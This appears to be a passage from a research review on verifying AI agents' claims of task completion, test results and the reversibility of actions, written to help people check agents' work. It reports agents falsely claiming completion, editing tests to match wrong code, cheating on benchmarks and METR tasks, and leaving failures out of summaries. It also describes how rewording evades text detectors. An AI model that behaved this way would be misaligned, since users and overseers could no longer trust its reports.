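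This under-reporting may not always be a fault. The simulator records that the phone works as soon as the last setting changes, but the agent may have no evidence of this until the customer confirms it. On ordinary repair tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 42 chances to report completion before the customer wrote anything like "it works now", and did not report it in any of them. A careful technician would probably wait too. The model also withheld the "completed" tag in tasks that should end with a transfer to a human, possibly because it interpreted the word to mean that the customer's problem was solved. A comparison with the recorded state counts both behaviours as errors, although waiting for the customer's confirmation may reflect good judgement.

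This also bears on Advani's telecom result. The benchmark has a mode with no customer, where the agent ends the task by calling a function named `done`. In this mode, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30 of 114 tasks, and GPT-4.1 on 63. In one run, the agent called `done` when the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. Wang and colleagues caution that a score of zero doesn't by itself prove a false claim. Still, the case fits the idea that a customer who can see the phone prevents some premature claims.

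They also ran a controlled test of what models take "completed" to mean. In scripted conversations with one step left to do, they withdrew the tool for that step and assigned the step to another system. The task was just as unfinished as before, but the rate of false "completed" reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Because they made both changes together, they couldn't tell how much of the increase came from losing the tool and how much from handing over the work. The models may plausibly have meant that their own part was finished. Anyone whose software acts on the word "completed" should therefore specify whether it covers the agent's share or the whole job.

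### Can a second model catch false claims?

An LLM judge would be a convenient substitute where nobody can query the state directly. Advani tested LLM judges, as did Bai and colleagues, and their results seem to conflict.

Advani showed five models about 300 runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task in each. Each model was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Advani tried six ways of asking, one of which supplied the task's answer key. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the run without the agent's closing message.

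Bai and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra in a fresh session as their judge and gave it the task instructions and the last camera images that the agent saw before declaring completion. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

A judge that rejects every claim catches all the false ones, so assessing a judge's accuracy also requires the rate at which it accepts true claims. This judge accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. For a judge that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the catch rate and the acceptance rate, which is about 0.83 for Claude Code and 0.90 for Codex. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't explain the gap.

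The choice of tasks partly explains these figures, which cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as whether the robot had played the right tune, because the judge rejected many true completions there. They left out a seventh because neither agent succeeded at it. These exclusions were reasonable for finding out how many failures were visible, but they make the judge look better than it would on a random selection of tasks.

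The evidence also differed. A final image shows part of the state directly, such as a domino lying flat, while a judge reading a transcript has to infer from tool calls and replies whether the customer got what they were supposed to get. But Advani's test with the answer key suggests that missing information is not the main problem, because the judges made poor use of it even when they had most of what they needed. Three judges received the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, which they could have compared with the calls in the transcript. Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.63 and GPT-4o from 0.49 to 0.53, while Llama 3.3 stayed at 0.53.

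That points to the models as the explanation. Advani's judges all date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest of them did best. GPT-6 Astra is newer still. Some evidence also suggests that a better judge can find more in a transcript. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) gave GPT-5 the company policy and the correct answer and had it search τ-bench transcripts for broken rules. When they checked 131 flagged airline runs themselves, they upheld about 94% or 95% of the flags, but they did not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

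Finally, the judge in the robot study never read the agent's account. Advani found that three judges rated runs with confident completion phrases as much more complete than runs with admissions of failure. Removing the closing message improved four of the five judges, but only slightly. In the robot study, Codex ran on the same model as the judge and had received the same images, yet the two disagreed in one episode. Codex mentioned that "one blue domino fell during handling" but still reported a finished chain. The fresh judge saw the fallen domino and concluded that the chain was broken.

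The two studies differed in the model, the evidence and the exposure to the agent's words, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference in results. Running GPT-6 Astra on Advani's transcripts would answer much of this. Until then, the limit of 0.65 is best taken as a result about five older models reading transcripts, not LLM judges in general.

Advani's other test of judges, on AppWorld, is weaker evidence than it looks. The best score was 0.54, but the test contained only failed runs, half reported falsely as "success" and half reported honestly as "fail". A judge that could tell perfectly whether a task was complete would reject every run and score 0.5.

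### Cheap text detectors

Advani's alternative to a large language model judge is a standard statistical classifier, fitted to runs whose outcome is already known. It counts words and pairs of words in the transcript and gives more weight to the rarer ones. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

The detector's AUROC on τ²-bench was 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and about 0.83 when the test tasks were new. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to just under 0.7. The detector therefore probably learns, in part, which requests tend to go wrong, and those patterns don't transfer well to another business. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version's AUROC recovered to about 0.8. Somebody still has to check the state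 of those runs to label them, so the detector can extend a state check to more runs but can't replace it.

Such a detector would pick runs for a person to review. Advani's rates imply that about 70 of every 1,000 test runs were false successes. The reviewer's workload would be roughly as follows.

| Runs flagged out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
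| 50 | 36 | 14 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 8 |

At a flag rate of 10%, precision is 50%, so half of the flags are wrong. That is useful if a person then checks the refunds table, but not good enough for a system that reverses refunds automatically.

Advani also reports that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge at the same flag rate. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published rates imply that about 45% of the runs in its test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the detector's. If 450 of 1,000 runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 100 runs can find only 22% of them, and the best judge found 13%. The AUROCs, 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the mix of runs in this way. They still favour the detector, but by a smaller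 margin.

The detector is also sensitive to wording. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the endings of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, without altering the tool calls. The detector changed its verdict to "false success" on 10 of them. Those 10 verdicts were correct, because a failed run with a confident claim of success meets the study's definition of a false success, although Advani counts the changes as the weakness. The larger worry is that the detector did not flag the other 40.

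An agent's developer could accidentally make this worse by training the agent with a penalty for every run that the detector flags. The agent might then learn to avoid the telltale phrases rather than the false claims. Some researchers examine a model's internal activations instead, partly because the wording of a report is easy to change.

### A correct result by a forbidden route

A state check covers only the final state, so it can miss violations along the way. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and only writing changes the database. If an agent looks up another customer's address or misstates the refund policy, the final database is the same as if it had behaved properly. A state check can also miss a forbidden write. If the policy requires an identity check before any refund, and the agent skips it but refunds the right person, the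 refunds table still matches the target exactly.

Cao and colleagues re-examined the successful runs of three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. They kept a success only if a GPT-5 judge found that the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. About 27% of GPT-5's own successes failed at least one of these conditions, and the highest share was 78%, for Mistral Large 3 on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 had a higher success rate than Kimi K2 Thinking under the original standard (68% to 61%) but a lower one under the stricter standard (16% to 27%).

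Actions against the policy made up between 24% and 35% of the violations in the airline runs, depending on the model, so these figures don't mean that up to 78% of successes involved a forbidden action. Many of the other violations were misstatements of policy or data. The method gives a slightly wrong sentence about fares the same weight as an unauthorised refund, and a company would want to separate the two.

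False claims of completion also occur in runs scored as successes. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers that it would carry out an action they had just confirmed, then made no tool call. Such a run can still pass if the target didn't include the action. In a few cases, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The action never ran, the database did not change, and the benchmark recorded an unearned success. Advani's 8,146 successes would include any such runs.

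In tests of office tasks, Baek and colleagues also found that agents often completed the work while reading data they didn't need or sending it to people who shouldn't have it. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. An agent can also look safe only because it failed before writing an email that could have leaked data. Baek and colleagues therefore marked the affected safety criteria as not applicable in such cases and tracked how often this happened.

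A program can still check some rules of conduct. If the harness records every tool call in order, a fixed query can show whether an identity check came before the refund. It is harder to check whether the agent explained the refund policy correctly, because someone has to read what it told the customer and compare that with the policy.

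## Experiments on whether agents' test results can be believed

A coding agent usually supports its claim that a task is complete by running tests. A test calls the code with a known input and compares the result with an expected value. For the refund function, it might check that a refund on a $245 order sends the customer $245. A test result is better evidence than the agent's closing message because it comes from running the code. However, the agent often writes the tests, runs them and interprets the output, so it can still report a pass for faulty code.

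### Four claims in "all tests pass"

The sentence "all tests pass" makes four claims, and a reviewer has to check each of them.

| Claim | How it can be false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran | The agent invented the run, or the test program found no tests | Re-run them and read the number of tests as well as the exit code |
| They ran on this version of the code | The agent edited the code after the last run | Re-run them on the exact version delivered |
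| They passed | The agent misread the output, or changed a test until it passed | Compare the test files with the originals before the re-run |
| Passing shows that the code is right | The tests miss the fault | Run tests the agent has not seen, and plant faults to see whether the tests catch them |

For a clean re-run, the reviewer starts with an empty machine, fetches the delivered version by its identifier, installs the recorded versions of any libraries it needs, and runs the tests. Fixing the version this way is called pinning, and it matters because "the latest version" may change between the agent's run and the reviewer's. The reviewer uses an empty machine because a file left over from earlier work can make a test pass when it would otherwise fail. A signed record of the original run can sometimes replace the re-run.

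In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) found that agents sometimes submitted a different version of their code from the one they had tested. They set 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which simulates how a structure bends or stretches by dividing it into small pieces, and studied 249 runs in which an agent submitted a wrong program. In 15 of these (6.0%), the agent had changed the code after its last test. Fourteen of the 15 came from a simple harness that accepted a submission whenever the last program run had exited with code zero, without checking that the submitted code was the code that had run.

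In another 30 runs (12.0%), the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code. Kimi K3, for example, wrote a test with the correct expected stress, then replaced that value with a calculation that reproduced its own wrong answer. To catch this, the reviewer would need versions of the test saved during the run, which would show the expected value changing soon after a failure. Comparing files with the originals would not catch it, because the agent wrote the test and no original exists.

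Re-runs and file comparisons can't show whether the tests were any good. To address this, someone else can write tests from the requirements and hide them from the agent until it has delivered its work, so that it can't fit its code to them. This protection weakens if the agent can resubmit many times, since it can learn a little about the hidden tests from each result.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches faults. The reviewer makes a small change to the code, such as turning "at most" into "less than", and runs the tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the fault. The reviewer then restores the code and plants the next fault.

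mutation score = faults caught / (faults planted − faults that do not change the code's behaviour)

Suppose the policy allows refunds up to 30 days after purchase and up to the price paid. The agent has written two tests for the $245 order, one checking that a $245 refund goes through after 10 days and the other that it is refused after 40 days. Both tests pass on the original code. The reviewer then plants five faults in the code.

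| Planted fault | 10-day test | 40-day test | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 no longer counts as in time | Passes | Passes | No |
| The refund must be less than the price | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Meeting either condition is enough | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| No limit on the amount | Passes | Passes | No |
| No time limit | Passes | Fails | Yes |

The score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The two undetected faults show that the suite needs a test for a refund on exactly day 30 and another for a refund of, say, $300. Adding both raises the score to 100%.

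Even a perfect score doesn't show that the code is right. If the real policy allows only 14 days, but the agent wrote 30 into both the code and the tests, the tests would still catch all five faults. Mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code, not whether the expected values are correct.

Hamdi and colleagues avoided this problem by using programs they already knew to be correct. They asked 15 models to write tests for the finite element tasks without running anything. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the correct program and rejected every faulty version assigned to it. They scored each attempt by the fraction of its tests that succeeded, then averaged the scores over attempts and tasks.

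Testing scores ranged from 34.7% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at programming, writing correct programs in 87.1% of attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs in just 54.1% of attempts but ranked third at testing, with 74.3%. A model's skill at writing code is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its tests. The scores depend on which faults the researchers planted, and a different set could change the ranking.

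### What a pass is worth

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents reach the right verdict when they check their own work. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 command-line tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark. The harness included no instructions to check anything.

Three LLM judges read each transcript and marked the first tool call after which a complete solution existed, whether or not it was correct. They also recorded whether the agent then checked this candidate solution, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error. Luo and colleagues then replayed each run up to the marked call and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result. This worked for 98% of the candidates they tried.

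In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. It wrote a proof and ran the proof checker, which reported an error. That version also failed the official tests when replayed, so the error counted as correctly detected. The agent then fixed the proof and the final version passed, which counted as a successful repair.

Averaged over the ten models, the results were:

- Agents checked their first complete candidate in 99.53% of runs.
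- Their checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong candidates.
- When a check reported an error, the candidate was wrong 92.65% of the time.
- When a check passed, the candidate was correct only 51.52% of the time.
- Agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they had correctly detected.

Reports of errors are so reliable, and passes so unreliable, because most first candidates were wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates are correct, which is close to the measured average of 32%. About 90% of the correct candidates pass the agent's check, which gives 271 deserved passes. The check also passes about 39% of the 700 wrong ones, which adds 270 undeserved passes. Only half of the 541 passes are deserved.

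Suppose an outside check passes correct candidates just as often but catches 95% of the wrong ones. It would let through only 35 wrong candidates, so 271 of its 306 passes (89%) would go to correct candidates. In the odds formula, the likelihood ratio of a pass would rise from 2.3 to 18.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | First candidates correct | Wrong candidates detected | Passes that were deserved | Final solutions correct |
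|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 78% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, detected a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5, but its passes were much less trustworthy because so many of its candidates were wrong. The four models with the best final results all detected less than 60% of their wrong candidates, and the other six all detected more. As with the robot agents that wrote programs, the mistakes that the best models still make may be harder to notice.

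The 51.52% figure applies to the first check of a first draft, but a user normally sees only the final report. Agents often improved their work after that check. GPT-5.5's success rate rose by about 29 percentage points between the first draft and the final solution, and only about 19 of those points came from repairing errors found in the first check. Later checks presumably led to most of the remaining gain. A pass in the final check should therefore be more reliable than a pass in the first, though the study doesn't measure how much more.

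Hamdi and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how often a clean exit is followed by a correct program. With their simple harness, the last program run before each submission had to exit with code zero. Of 510 runs, 501 ended in a submission, and 146 of those submissions (29%) were wrong, so about 71% of clean exits were followed by a correct program. However, these were different models and tasks, and the last run wasn't necessarily a good test or even a test at all.

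The judges' labels are another source of error in Luo and colleagues' results. On 20 transcripts that people had reviewed, the individual judges got all the labels right between 77% and 87% of the time. Voting among three judges probably helps, but the labels aren't accurate enough to justify the decimals in the results.

### Training agents to check better

Luo and colleagues also tried to train three Qwen3.5 models to check their work better. In ordinary distillation, a smaller "student" model learns by imitating complete runs of a stronger "teacher". The student therefore sees the teacher check the teacher's drafts, which may contain different mistakes from the student's.

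In their alternative, the student worked until it had a complete candidate. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, instructed to check the work, repair any fault and check again. The researchers kept only runs that passed the official tests, removed the instruction, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's part. Both methods used the same tasks and number of examples, roughly 7,500 per model.

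| Model | Before training | Ordinary distillation | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

These are success rates on TerminalBench 2.1. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes that the training did not target, ordinary distillation lowered the success rate by 6 to 26 percentage points. With the new method, the change ranged from −2 to +4 points.

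Success rose by 12.7 points on average, with 5.5 points coming from better first candidates and 7.2 from improvement after the first candidate. This is a good result for getting more tasks done, but it is less clear that the trained models' passes deserve more trust. Luo and colleagues do not report how often a trained model's pass was deserved, which somebody relying on its test report would need to know.

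### Why the checks miss errors

Hamdi and colleagues used LLM judges to sort the faults in the agents' checks into six categories, and a run could fall into several. The most common fault was poor coverage, which occurred in 73.1% of the 249 wrong submissions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3% of the wrong submissions, the agent relied on general properties that many wrong programs also have, such as a matrix being symmetric.

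In 28.5% of cases, the tests shared an error with the code. For example, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter, used the misreading in both its program and its expected results, and passed its own tests. A clean re-run would not reveal this kind of error, and neither would mutation testing if the tests were otherwise thorough. In a further 4.4% of cases, the tests were too lenient to find anything. For example, a test by GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the movement being measured, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

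These percentages describe only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often poor coverage leads to a wrong program. Sorting the cases into categories also required judgement. Three LLM judges agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

The researchers then had one model write the program and a different model write tests from the task description, without seeing the source code or the first model's conversation. Only the tester could approve a submission. In one run, Fable 5.1's program matched a known solution to within about 0.00000000001 but failed 7 of the 15 tests GPT-6 Astra had written. After two corrections, it passed all 27 tests Astra had accumulated by then, as well as the official evaluation.

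When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, 6 of 85 approved programs were wrong. When they swapped roles, 10 were wrong. Working alone in a single attempt, Astra had gotten about 15 of 85 programs wrong and Fable 11. So Astra improved considerably with a separate tester, while Fable hardly improved.

Even Astra's improvement may not be due to the tester. The programmer could run its code in the paired setting but not in the single attempt, and the study did not test Astra or Fable with code execution but no tester. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and propose a comparison with equal computing budgets. The experiment does show that a second model's approval can be wrong, as it was in 16 of 170 cases. Two models may also misunderstand the task in the same way.

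### Tests that no correct program can pass

When a test is wrong, an agent should report the problem. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, either by changing one expected value or by adding a test that conflicted with another. They told agents in the prompt to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

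On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% when one value in the tests was changed and 54% when the tests conflicted. On 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% when one value was changed.

The 76% figure does not estimate how many ordinary passes are dishonest, because ordinary tests can usually be passed honestly. An agent may also sometimes have believed the altered test and misread the instructions. This explanation is weaker for conflicting tests, because both tests cannot be right under any reading of the task.

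The rates depended heavily on what the agent could do and what the prompt told it:

| Change | Model and tasks | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench, conflicting tests | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3, LiveCodeBench, conflicting tests | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench, conflicting tests | 54% | 9% |
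| Option to stop and call for a human | o3, SWE-bench, conflicting tests | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the violation rate close to zero for the models Zhong and colleagues tried, but those models also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on the original tasks but did not stop all the violations. A company could still protect its test files this way with little downside, and add a clear way for the agent to report tests that appear wrong.

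Zhong and colleagues also used two Claude models to look for the violations in transcripts. The models caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the agent's changes are spread over a larger project. In some of the missed cases, the agent had given a plausible technical reason for the change and the model accepted it.

All these models date from 2025, but the problem persists in later ones. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic describes office-style tasks that were deliberately made impossible, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. Mythos 5 was slightly more likely than Opus 4.8 to work around the obstacle instead of reporting it, whichever prompt it received. Prompts that discouraged workarounds lowered the rate.

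### Whether agents report bad results

An agent can run a good test, see it fail and leave the failure out of its report. Section 6.3.5 of the Mythos 5 card describes two experiments on this kind of omission.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave models a small program and a dataset to analyse. Either the data contained a planted flaw or the program handled the data badly. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both noticed the problem every time, but Mythos 5 was less direct about it. In one case, 2 of 42 user records had no age, and the program counted those users as aged zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and said so. Mythos 5 kept the zeros as an existing "convention", warned that they pulled the averages down, and offered a one-line fix.

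Anthropic counts the second response as weaker, but both users learned about the missing ages. Some users might prefer an agent that asks before changing the calculation. But Opus 4.8's report is safer for someone who reads the result and skips the warning.

The other experiment tested summaries of coding work. Anthropic gave each model a transcript of work that had gone wrong, with failing tests, missing features or decisions that nobody had approved, and asked for a status report or a description of the change. Some of the requests said that the work looked great. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other versions tested.

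The "more than half" figure applies to a deliberately difficult set of transcripts, in which the original model had already misled the user and the model being tested had not done the work itself. Anthropic also calls all the evaluations in this part of the card "toy" evaluations and warns that short tasks are a poor guide to long ones. The warning seems justified, since Mythos 5 falsely claimed during real use to have done end-to-end testing, and success on a small dataset with one planted flaw doesn't rule out such claims.

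### Errors in outside tests

The official tests, which have been treated as the truth so far, also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people reviewed before its release in 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended against relying on it.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Useful Machines reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description, and that some tests rejected code that worked. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. But 59.4% would be a bad estimate for the whole benchmark, because models tend to fail problems with faulty tests, which makes those problems more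 common in the audited group.

The benchmark also had an error in the opposite direction. Its tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the solutions during training and can pass without being able to solve similar new problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI later audited it too and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

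Overly strict tests mainly make failures less informative, while lenient tests and leaked solutions make passes less informative. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the outside check catches 95% of the wrong ones and accepts 90% of the correct ones. If it still caught 95% of the wrong ones but accepted only 70% of the correct ones, it would pass 210 correct and 35 wrong candidates. The share of passes that are correct would be 86%, almost as high as before, but the share of rejected candidates that are actually correct would rise from 4% to 12%.

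An agent can also pass an outside test by breaking the rules. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

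METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated, so the estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating. METR published the first and last figures below, and R&D World also gives the middle one.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
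| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The same runs give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. Much of the uncertainty comes from the longest tasks, which most influence the estimate of the task length at which the success rate falls to half. Leaving out the cheating runs removed the data for several of these tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

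METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate what the model can do. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is the most relevant for someone deciding whether to hand over a job, because they can't use a result obtained by cheating. But the 11.3 hours it gives depends on METR having found the cheating, since any run it missed still counts as a success.

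## Theory and experiments on whether an action can be undone

A reviewer can check a reported test result by re-running the test on the delivered code, but can't re-run an undo that nobody has tried. An agent's claim that "this can be undone" is also too vague to check, because it doesn't specify who would undo the action, with what access, by what date, and how much must be restored.

In an invented example, an agent deletes a shared folder of invoices. For 30 days, any employee can restore the folder from the recycle bin. After that, only an administrator can recover it, from a backup the company keeps for a year. Meanwhile, a payment program finds the folder empty and misses a supplier's due date. On day 40, the claim that the deletion can be undone is true for the administrator but false for the employee. If the claim also covers the late payment, it is false for both. A testable version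 is "an administrator can restore every file, with its old contents, within a year of the deletion", with a note that the claim doesn't cover payments.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, give the same elements a mathematical form. For an action a taken in a state s, they define its degree of reversibility within K steps as

φ_K(s, a) = highest probability of getting back to s within K steps

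where the maximum is over all strategies open to the actor. The strategies represent the actor's powers, K is the time limit, and the boundary is whatever the modeller includes in s. Without randomness, φ_K is either 0 or 1. A modeller who leaves the supplier out of s will give the deleted folder a score of 1, even though the supplier was paid late.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The second class, R1, depends on their three conditions for exact restoration, which in short are a full record, the authority to write it back, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change.

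| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes within the boundary | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can later remove | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
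| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a user's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | Sending a confidential file to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst one, but the scheme excludes notifications that are only incidental to a change. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar could therefore count as restorable even though every guest has received an email about it. A supervisor who cares about the guests needs a stricter definition of "restorable".

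Preparation can change an action's reversibility class. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an edit to a private file was R1 when the harness had saved the old contents and confirmed the copy. When the copy failed, the same edit was R4 and the harness withheld it.

### Compensating transactions

A database transaction is a group of operations that succeeds or fails as a whole, and a long one can delay other work. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into shorter ones so that other work could run between them. The database guarantees that either all the shorter transactions succeed or it runs compensating transactions to amend the partial result.

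*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of language-model agents. It pairs each operation T with a compensating operation C. For a trip, T₁ might book a hotel, T₂ a train and T₃ a flight. If the flight booking fails, the system runs C₂ to cancel the train and then C₁ to cancel the hotel. It works backwards because later bookings may depend on earlier ones. SagaLLM also records each operation's inputs, outputs and dependencies, so that it doesn't rely on a model to recall a hotel booking made many messages earlier.

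Chang and Geng describe the result of a failed run as a "coherently compensated return to the original state", which is too strong for most bookings. The hotel may keep a fee, and it may have turned away another guest while the room was taken. The free cancellation period may also have ended by the time the flight fails, in which case C₁ fails too. Checking an agent's claim that it has reversed the trip requires looking up each reservation with the hotel and the railway, then looking for fees on the card statement.

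### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

Reinforcement learning trains a program, through trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase, because nobody thought to include the vase in the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general penalty that would not require a list of everything breakable. Their agent maximises

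task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

where β sets the weight of the penalty. A large enough task reward can outweigh it, so the agent can still break eggs to make an omelette.

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = highest expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps from x to y under the best strategy, and γ is 1 or slightly less. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. The deviation is then 1 minus the reachability of the baseline.

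This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so after breaking one vase the agent has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d = average over all states z of max(R(baseline; z) − R(current; z), 0)

Three vases, each intact or broken, have eight possible states if everything else in the room is ignored. Breaking one vase makes the four states in which it is intact unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one reachable state, and the penalty is 7/8. The penalty increases with the amount of damage, but rather weakly. With a hundred vases, the penalty is still 0.5 for breaking the first one and almost 1 for breaking all hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by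 how much people value them, which could help.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. In one simulated world, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the dish is uneaten, an agent using relative reachability takes it off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Comparing the world with what it would have been had the agent done nothing removes this incentive but creates another. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of the belt saved it, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and projecting the effects of both into the future.

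Even this version fails to penalize some side effects. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing at any moment, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The exact method also compares every pair of states, which is feasible in a small grid but not for a company's servers. The lesson about baselines still applies to undoing an action. The right target is usually the state things would be in now if the agent had skipped the mistaken action, including whatever other people have done since.

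### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility from experience. They reason that if event A comes before event B in recorded runs but never after it, the step from A to B is probably irreversible. They train a neural network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. They call the probability that the old state comes after the new one the action's "empirical reversibility", and prove that it is at least half the real chance of returning to the old state under the agent's current behaviour.

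The inequality sets only an upper limit on the agent's chance of returning. If the empirical reversibility is 0.01, the chance is at most 2%. If it is 0.4, the chance is at most 80% and could be far lower. A low value is therefore evidence that the agent won't get back, but a high value doesn't prove that it will.

A low value may also mean only that the agent never tried to go back. The theory handles this by assuming that the agent takes every available action with at least some minimum probability. This guarantees a minimum empirical reversibility for any action that can be undone, but that minimum becomes very small when the way back is long. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push that takes at least 17 moves to reverse. If the agent picks each move at least 5% of the time, the theory guarantees an empirical reversibility of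 only 0.05¹⁷ / 2, or about 4 × 10⁻²³, which is too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment.

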